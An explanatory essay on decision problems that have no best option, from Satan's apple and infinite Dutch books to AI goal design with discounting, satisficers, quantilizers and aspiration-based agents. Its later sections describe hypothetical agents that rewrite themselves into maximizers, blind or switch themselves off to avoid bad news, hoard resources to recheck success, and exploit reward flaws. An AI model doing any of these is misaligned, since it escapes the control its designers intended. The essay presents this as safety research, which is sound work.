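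*A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon 2011) describes a different problem with infinite sequences of decisions. In its cases, an agent can respond rationally to any single choice but not to all of them, even though the choices are independent. If Arntzenius and colleagues are right, Eve can respond rationally to every offer, but doing so leads to disaster.

Their verdict also depends on causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect after learning that one has done it. If advisor 37 thinks the others reason much as he does, his refusal is evidence that they refuse too. An evidential decision theorist would count that as a reason to refuse, even though refusing does not affect the others.

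With Meacham's numbers, quite weak evidence would be enough to justify refusing a slice. Slice 1 is worth 1/2 and expulsion is worth −10, so refusing the slice is better if it lowers the probability of expulsion by more than five percentage points, ignoring any change in how much of the rest of the apple Eve can expect to eat. Slice 37 is worth less than a hundred-billionth of a unit, so a tiny change in probability would outweigh it. Meacham assumes that Eve's decisions are not evidence about one another, in which case she takes every slice on either theory. Bales defends causal decision theory in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, but considers that reading contrived, since taking one slice would normally be strong evidence that Eve will take others.

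### Good bets that add up to a certain loss

Eve incurs a special penalty if she takes infinitely many slices of the apple. Pruss suggests this matters because the overall result is not the sum of the results of her separate choices. But Arntzenius and colleagues give an example, originally from Vann McGee, in which the overall result is the sum of the separate results. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an endless list of bets on when that will happen. Each bet pays or costs money on the outcomes shown and is otherwise void.

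| | Tails first on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 | $0.0625 |
| All bets together | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

The expected value of a bet is the average of its results, weighted by their probabilities. Bet 2, for example, has an expected value of 1/4 × $9 − 1/2 × $4 = $0.25. Bet 1 also costs Bill $1 if the coin never lands tails, but this has probability 0. For each later bet, Ivan doubles the previous loss and adds $2, and doubles the previous gain and adds $3. Every bet therefore has a positive expected value.

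If Bill takes every bet, he loses a dollar whatever happens. If, for example, the coin first lands tails on toss 3, he wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4. Ivan can therefore collect his dollar without tossing the coin.

If Bill stops after three bets, he avoids the $22 loss and keeps the $21 whenever tails first comes up on toss 3. The three bets together have an expected value of $1.875, and the first n have an expected value of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars. With each extra bet, his one winning outcome pays about twice as much and is half as likely. If he takes every bet on the list, each win comes with a larger loss, so he can't come out ahead. The expected value of all the bets together is −$1, although the expected values of the separate bets add up to $2.

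Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many take accepting one as a sign of irrationality. They reason that a person who considers each bet favourable is committed to considering the whole package favourable, although she can work out that it must lose. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that she has no such commitment when the package is infinite. Eve considers each slice worth taking, but not the whole apple. They conclude that infinite Dutch books prove nothing about rationality.

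This also removes one objection to the fair draw among infinitely many worlds. Suppose God picks one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel gives each the same infinitesimal probability. For each planet n, Satan offers Gabriel a bet that pays him 1/2ⁿ dollars if God does not pick that planet and loses him $2 if God does. Each bet looks favourable, but if Gabriel takes them all, he wins less than $1 and loses $2. Arntzenius and colleagues do not think this loss discredits his probabilities. If he can choose all his bets at once, he should take a finite number of them, and a larger number is always better.

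### One more day in Hell

In another of their examples, "Trumped", the disaster comes from endless postponement. Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. After ten such deals, Donald has spent ten days in Hell and is owed twenty in Heaven. He accepts every offer, so he spends eternity in Hell.

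Arntzenius and colleagues find a simpler mistake here than in Eve's case. Donald evaluates each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. What he ought to do depends on details the story omits, such as whether God comes back after a refusal.

If one refusal ends the offers, Donald comes out n days ahead by stopping after n deals, so there is no best point to stop. But he has no dominance argument for continuing. If he is sure he would accept every later offer, he should refuse today's, because accepting it means Hell forever. If he is sure he would refuse tomorrow's, he should accept today's. But if he always expects to stop tomorrow, he will accept every offer and stay in Hell forever. An artificial agent could postpone its task forever in the same way.

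### A drop at the limit

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, give a general account of such cases, which they say involve "discontinuity at infinity". Eve could take no slices, the first slice, the first two, and so on. The values of these selections are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, rising towards 1. The selections approach the whole apple, because each slice belongs to all of them from some point on. But the whole apple is worth −9, not 1. The value of Bill's first n bets likewise rises towards $2 as n grows, but the whole list is worth −$1.

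Bartha and his co-authors compare this with intransitive preferences that form a cycle. Someone with such preferences could pay a trader a small fee for each swap and end up back where she started, with less money. Many philosophers conclude from this "money pump" that such preferences are irrational.

Eve is also open to a money pump. Suppose she starts with a ticket for the whole apple, including expulsion. She would pay a little to exchange it for a ticket for no slices, then pay to add slice 1, slice 2, and so on, each time for half of what the slice is worth to her. Every exchange is a good deal, but after infinitely many of them she has a ticket for the whole apple again and has lost the fees. Her preferences contain no ordinary cycle, and it is reasonable to want both apple and the Garden. Bartha and his co-authors conclude that if nothing else solves the puzzle, money-pump arguments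 are invalid.

They examine two possible solutions and are not convinced that either is general enough. One is binding, but any rule that made it irrational to take every slice would have to apply only to agents who can bind themselves, so it would not help an Eve who cannot.

The other solution is deliberative dynamics, in which an agent's predictions about her own choices change as she deliberates. For each slice, Eve starts with a probability that she would take it if she had taken all the earlier ones. She uses these probabilities to work out which choice is better, adjusts them toward that choice, and repeats. If she is sure she will stop somewhere, expulsion is no threat, so each slice looks worth taking and its probability rises. If the probabilities become so high that after enough slices she is almost certain to take the rest, the later slices look dangerous and their probabilities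 fall.

Bartha and his co-authors prove that this process can settle only when every probability is 0 or 1. Some of the resulting positions make sense. If Eve is certain that taking slice 100 would lead her to take all the rest, she has a good reason to stop at 99. But she may instead be certain that she will take every slice. She will then remain certain even though stopping would be better, because the updating rule never changes a probability of 0 or 1. Bales reports that Bartha and his co-authors are unsure whether the approach covers every version of the puzzle. It is hard to see how it would help when refusing slice 100 doesn't affect whether Eve takes later slices.

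Kowalczyk (2021), in *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, has more confidence in money pumps and argues that, in an important range of infinite decision problems, they support principles that rule out such drops. One such principle, which Eve's preferences violate, is that if every option in a sequence is better than the one before, the option at the limit cannot be worse than the first. But Kowalczyk also observes that the appeal of these principles depends on what it means for options to be close to each other. Eve's finite selections get closer to the whole apple with each slice, but not in the respect she cares about most, because every one of them lets her stay in the Garden. The principle therefore gives her little reason to change her preferences.

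### Is an inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's ruin on her inability to bind herself and deny that this inability is a defect of rationality. Meacham generalises their defence into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising consequences in other debates.

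One of these debates concerns Newcomb's problem. You can take either the first box alone or both boxes, and the second always contains a thousand dollars. A highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the first box if she expected you to take only that one, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theorists take one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Evidential decision theorists usually leave richer, and they argue that this counts against causal decision theory.

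Causal decision theorists have replied with cases in which they would end up richer than evidential decision theorists. In an example from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. An evidential decision theorist always backs the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she is told she will win and loses less if she is told she will lose. She can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal decision theorist ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

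But an evidential decision theorist who can bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any announcement, so under the Binding Principle the example does not count against her theory. Binding does not help the causal decision theorist with Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her prediction before he was born. So the principle that protects causal decision theory from Satan's apple also deprives it of a reply to one of the main arguments against it.

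The principle would also excuse some strange behaviour. In a case from Reed Richter, a man stands in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each. Death is waiting in whichever city she predicted he would choose. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is there, so he turns back, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. Following causal decision theory, he wanders for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach a city before the jackals come out at nightfall. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go straight there. Meacham thinks the wandering still counts against the theory.

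These consequences will not trouble everyone, and an evidential decision theorist may welcome the result about Newcomb's problem. Meacham's more basic objection is that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different choice, and how well a theory does there is irrelevant to how well it does in the original choice. He grants that a theory would have an excuse if no theory could avoid the disaster without binding, but some theories can. On what he calls cohesive decision theory, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the outset if she could. This permits Eve to stop at some point even though nothing prevents her from continuing.

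Cohesive decision theory still needs a way to deal with the lack of a best plan. Meacham stipulates that when no option has the highest expected utility, an agent may choose any option that is close enough to the least upper bound. Eve may then stop after twenty slices, for example, even though she is certain that taking the twenty-first would do her no harm. Arntzenius and colleagues would consider that irrational. Meacham replies that this objection assumes the standard theory, which is the point in dispute. Eve fares better under his theory, but only because she chooses from her earlier point of view, despite what she can see when the slice is in front of her.

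Bales defends causal decision theory without relying on binding. Critics object that Eve foreseeably ends up worse off than she could have been. Bales points out that every sequence of choices open to her has this result, since each is worse than some other. If that makes a sequence irrational, then every sequence is irrational, whichever theory she follows. He accepts that causal decision theory may not apply to all infinite cases, but sees that as a reason to limit its scope rather than reject it.

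He also answers an argument based on Martin Peterson's "Jacob's Ladder". Jacob receives a series of favourable bets that ends when he refuses one, and he is certain to lose his stake if he never refuses. If Jacob is sure he will accept all the later bets, causal decision theory recommends refusing the present one. If he is not sure, he cannot foresee his loss. This is a good answer for Jacob, and also for Donald if a refusal ends God's offers. It is not a good answer for Eve, because she can foresee everything and still has a dominance argument for taking each slice.

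Eve's defence therefore depends on the claim that every sequence is worse than some other. The claim is true, but the differences vary greatly in size. If she stops after ten slices, she misses less than a thousandth of the apple, while taking every slice leaves her 10 units short of the least upper bound. A critic can object to the size of the loss rather than to its existence, and appeal to the ranking that Arntzenius and colleagues themselves recommend, on which taking every slice is worse than taking none.

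## Setting goals for AI agents that maximize

An artificial agent can postpone a reward forever, much as Donald postpones Heaven. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. In each numbered cycle, it can wait or act. Waiting earns no reward. The first time it acts, in cycle k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 in cycle 2, 0.9 in cycle 10 and 0.99 in cycle 100.

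If the agent lives for m cycles, its best plan is to act in cycle m. If it lives forever, acting in any cycle is worse than acting one cycle later. The rewards have a least upper bound of 1, which no plan reaches, and never acting gives a reward of 0.

The lack of a best plan doesn't determine what a machine will do. A program that searched for the best plan might run forever, or it might return whatever plan it had found when its search time ran out. Hutter takes the best plan for an agent with a finite lifetime and lets the lifetime grow. The longer the lifetime, the later the agent acts, so in the limit it always waits and earns nothing. Hutter writes that "immortal agents are lazy". Each finite agent chooses well, but the limit of their plans is the worst plan. Satan's apple has a similar drop at the limit.

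Maximizing the average reward per cycle over an endless future does not help. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter points out that changing finitely many rewards does not change this average. An agent could therefore waste its first million cycles without lowering its average.

Looking only a few steps ahead, as chess programs do, doesn't help either. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes an agent that looks two steps ahead and can move either right or up. Moving up immediately gives a reward of 1/2, and moving right and then up gives 2/3, so the agent moves right. It then sees that moving right again and then up would give 3/4, so it moves right again. It continues this way and never gets a reward. The agent has a best plan at every step, but it fails because it never carries one out. If it had bound itself to its first plan, it would have received 2/3.

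### What discounting repairs

The standard fix is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, moving up at once is worth 0.5, after one step 0.6, after two steps 0.6075 and after three about 0.58. The agent therefore moves right twice and then up. It also keeps to this plan, because each step that passes changes the value of all the remaining times for moving up by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

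When rewards have a ceiling, discounting always gives a choice of this kind a best date. Suppose no reward exceeds 1 and some date has a discounted value of 0.6. A reward at step 5 or later is worth at most 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the best date must be among the finitely many earlier ones, and a finite set always has a best member.

Discounting can also work when rewards grow without limit, provided they grow slowly enough. Suppose a reward collected at time t is worth t, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. Waiting from step 9 to step 10 multiplies the reward by 10/9, which cancels the discount, so the two dates tie for the best discounted value, about 3.49. But if the reward is 2ᵗ, its discounted value is 1.8ᵗ, which grows forever, and the agent has no best date. A factor of 0.4 would make it collect immediately, and a factor of 0.5 would make every date equally good. No fixed factor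 works for every reward, because a reward that is multiplied by 2 at the second step, 3 at the third, 4 at the fourth and so on eventually outgrows any fixed discount.

Discounting also makes an agent short-sighted. Hutter estimates that a discount factor of 0.95 prevents an agent from planning more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. Whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead than it allows. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

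This gives designers a reason to choose a factor close to 1. In Hutter's waiting example, a factor of 0.99 makes cycles 10 and 11 tie for best, with rewards of 0.9 and about 0.91. A factor of 0.9999 moves the tie to cycles 100 and 101, where the reward is about 0.99. A designer who cares only about the undiscounted reward can always do better by moving the factor closer to 1, but at 1 itself the agent waits forever. For that designer, choosing the factor is a no-best-option problem. Hutter comes close to saying this when he notes that a factor below 1 must be fixed in advance and asks how to do it.

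He sees some appeal in weights that fall more slowly, such as 1/k² for cycle k. An agent with these weights looks further ahead as it gets older and still keeps to its plans. The designer doesn't have to pick a single time scale. In the waiting example, though, this agent acts in cycle 2 and gets only half of what it could have approached.

### A goal with a ceiling

A designer could instead cap the goal, for example by giving the agent a utility of 1 if it makes at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such an agent might keep working after making a million, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It could recount the paperclips, replace any that look defective, and build better instruments to count them.

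The agent's expected utility is its probability of success. If that probability is 1 − 1/2ⁿ after n rounds of checking, the rounds have the same values as the years in the bounded lifespan case, and no number of rounds is best. The cap limits the utility of success, but not the resources the agent will use for a tiny improvement. After twenty rounds, less than a millionth remains to gain, and an agent with no other goal will still use a whole factory to gain half of that.

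A computer that stores probabilities in the usual 64-bit format would store this one as exactly 1 after 54 rounds of checking. Further checking would then tie with stopping, so the agent's behaviour would depend on how it breaks ties.

Subtracting a penalty for each round is a more dependable fix. If the penalty is 0.001 units of utility, the agent stops after nine rounds, because the ninth adds about 0.002 and the tenth would add slightly less than 0.001. However, the penalty must cover everything the designer wants to protect. An agent penalized for using electricity but not land will economize only on electricity.

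### Agents that accept good enough

Another approach is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. It can find an acceptable plan even when there is no best one. But AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers.

His example is an agent that values each paperclip equally and accepts any plan expected to produce at least nine. A 90% chance of ten paperclips qualifies, but so does a plan to turn the whole planet into paperclips, because the rule sets no maximum. A reader of the post added that the agent would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten.

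Armstrong then argues that the agent may turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the agent would expect at least as much utility if it became a maximizer. If any strategy reaches the threshold, a maximizer given that strategy would reach it too. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer could be the easiest plan to find.

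Another reader constructed a case in which a satisficer's only acceptable plan is to become a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can refuse and get 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected total is 8.5, below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, which raises her expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself as one. The example assumes that Sally evaluates each move separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy at the start, she could plan to refuse the 9 without becoming a maximizer.

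Armstrong's general argument shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, but not that it would prefer to become one. If staying as it is also reaches the threshold, the agent has no preference between the two. Its choice then depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, which the threshold doesn't specify. The danger is still real, because "take the first acceptable plan you find" is a natural rule for a programmer to write, and that plan could be drastic.

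Attempts to tighten the definition cause other problems. Armstrong observes that if the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold again, it could blind itself or switch itself off on reaching it, to keep out bad news. Another option is to give no value to paperclips beyond the ninth. The agent would then reject the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble, but it would be maximizing a capped goal and could go on checking its nine paperclips forever.

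### A target that nothing reaches

A threshold can also be too high. In the bounded lifespan case, a threshold set at the ceiling of 1 would exclude every option. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated a satisficing program with a target it could not reach.

The researchers used a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown chances of paying out. Each of the eight arms paid 1 or 0, and the simulation drew each arm's chance of paying 1 at random from between 0 and 1. They measured regret, the total expected reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm, and averaged it over 1,000 simulations. In one condition, the target was halfway between the expected rewards of the two best arms, so only the best arm could meet it. In the other, the target was 1.0, which is higher than the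 best arm's expected reward of about 0.89 on average.

Their program scores each arm by multiplying its share of past trials by the amount its average reward exceeds the target, and picks the arm with the highest score. When some arm exceeds the target, the program settles on it. When every arm falls short, every score is negative, and a rarely tried arm scores better because its shortfall is multiplied by a smaller share.

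Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and the target is 1. The scores balance when the better arm has five-sixths of the trials, since 5/6 × 0.1 equals 1/6 × 0.5. The program therefore keeps giving about a sixth of its trials to the worse arm, each time getting 0.4 less reward on average. Shinriki and colleagues found the same pattern with eight arms, where regret grew in a straight line throughout the simulation when the target stayed at 1.0. A version that lowered its target in response to observed rewards had less regret, and also did better than SAT-UCB+, a rival satisficing method.

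The target caused the trouble, since related programs do well when they have a suitable one. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) tested a version that uses a neural network in 100 simulations of 10,000 choices each. This version had the lowest regret of all the methods compared, on both artificial data and readings from space shuttle sensors.

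These bandit problems have a best arm, so lowering the target eventually leads the program towards it. In a no-best-option case with unlimited value, no target is too high to reach, so the agent can never learn from failure that it should lower its target. The simulated programs are also far simpler than agents built on language models, which may respond to an unreachable target quite differently.

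### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit optimization in her paper *Quantilizers* (2016). She was concerned with goals that omit something their designers care about, such as a goal of making money on the stock market that doesn't rule out crashing it. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarized the method in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a trusted probability distribution over actions, perhaps based on how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

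This also gives an agent something definite to do when there is no best option. Suppose option n has a value of n and a probability of 1/2ⁿ under the trusted distribution. The mean value is then 2, and options 4 and above have a combined probability of 1/8. An agent with q = 1/8 picks 4 half the time, 5 a quarter of the time, 6 an eighth of the time and so on, for a mean value of 5.

The agent is at most 8 times as likely to pick any given option as the trusted distribution is. So if the options do hidden damage, the agent's expected damage is at most 8 times that of the trusted distribution, and in general at most 1/q times. For example, if option 20 does a million units of hidden damage, the expected damage is about 0.95 under the trusted distribution and about 7.6 for the agent.

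Halving q raises the mean value by 1, so by the stated goal alone a smaller q is always better and none is best. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, notes that as q approaches 0 a quantilizer picks the best action the trusted distribution contains. Here there is no such action. The designer needs information from outside the goal to choose q, such as an estimate of the hidden cost of the trusted distribution. If that cost is 0.1 units on average, the possibilities look like this:

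| q | Options the agent picks from | Mean value | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and above | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 1/2 | 2 and above | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1/4 | 3 and above | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 1/8 | 4 and above | 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 1/16 | 5 and above | 6 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 1/32 | 6 and above | 7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Now there is a best choice, q = 1/16, because the possible cost doubles with each row while the value rises by only 1. Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* that different settings of q give the best available trade-offs between the stated goal and the guarantee against hidden costs. The stated goal doesn't determine which trade-off to choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares adjusting q to turning a knob that seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, until the agent fails,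 possibly without warning. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from.

MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer may be a good way to reach a threshold, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if the trusted distribution makes it very unlikely. With q = 1/8, a one-in-a-million chance becomes at most eight in a million. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both points can be true, because the bound keeps an unusual action unlikely but gives no protection if the trusted distribution treats software improvements as routine and one of them happens to remove the method.

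The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten choices separately with q = 1/8, a particular sequence of actions can be 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. MIRI acknowledges that Taylor's ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested the method on three video game and simulation tasks with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward by leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to hop forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than it did. But the quantilizers clearly beat simple imitation of human players only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's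 guarantee. The guarantee applies to a perfect quantilizer, and Carey's programs could only approximate one from recorded examples. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Aiming for a target

The SatisfIA project, led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that don't maximize. The designer gives the agent an "aspiration", a constraint on the outcome. *Aspiration-based designs 2* presents the simplest version, in which the agent must make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. If one action leads to 80 paperclips and another to 120, an agent with a target of 100 can choose between them by tossing a fair coin. The project's algorithm works out a new target for each later step, and the team proves that the agent meets the original target if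 it is feasible.

This removes the ranking that caused the problem. An agent with a target of twenty years in the lifespan case can ask for twenty and has no reason to consider twenty-one better. The designer still has to choose the number. A target for expected value also barely restricts how the agent meets it. A 1% chance of 10,000 paperclips meets a target of 100 just as well as the coin toss does, so the project adds separate safety criteria for choosing among the ways to meet a target.

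Aspirations can also be ranges. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Heitzig and his co-authors consider an agent that starts as a satisficer, accepting anything from a threshold up to the highest attainable value. As the algorithm shifts and shrinks the range at each step, its upper end can fall below the maximum, so the agent avoids maximizing in situations where an ordinary satisficer would allow it. This improves on Armstrong's satisficer because the agent can now reject a plan for being too extreme. But the algorithm calculates its ranges from a minimizing policy and a maximizing one, and there is no maximizing policy in a no-best-option case. The designer would have to use some good but beatable policy as the upper reference point.

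### The price of optimizing less

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers would significantly reduce an agent's performance because they restrict its planning everywhere, including where strong optimization is harmless. It does not expect their benefits to justify this loss. This is a forecast, since the paper also acknowledges that most methods of limiting optimization had not been tested in frontier AI systems.

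Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize general-purpose systems, whatever its drawbacks. In their view, a trained system's goal always differs somewhat from what its developers intended, and strong enough optimization can turn a small difference into a disaster. They want a limit because nobody can tell in advance how much optimization would do this. But that uncertainty also makes it hard to say what principle would set the limit at one level rather than a slightly higher one.

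DeepMind is more hopeful about myopic training, which rewards an agent only for results within a short period and relies on an overseer to approve steps that look useful for the longer term. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that this can prevent language-model agents from exploiting flaws in their rewards through multi-step plans. But a short horizon also made the agent in *Time Consistent Discounting* move right forever. An overseer could prevent that by refusing to approve further delay, but would first have to decide how much waiting is enough.
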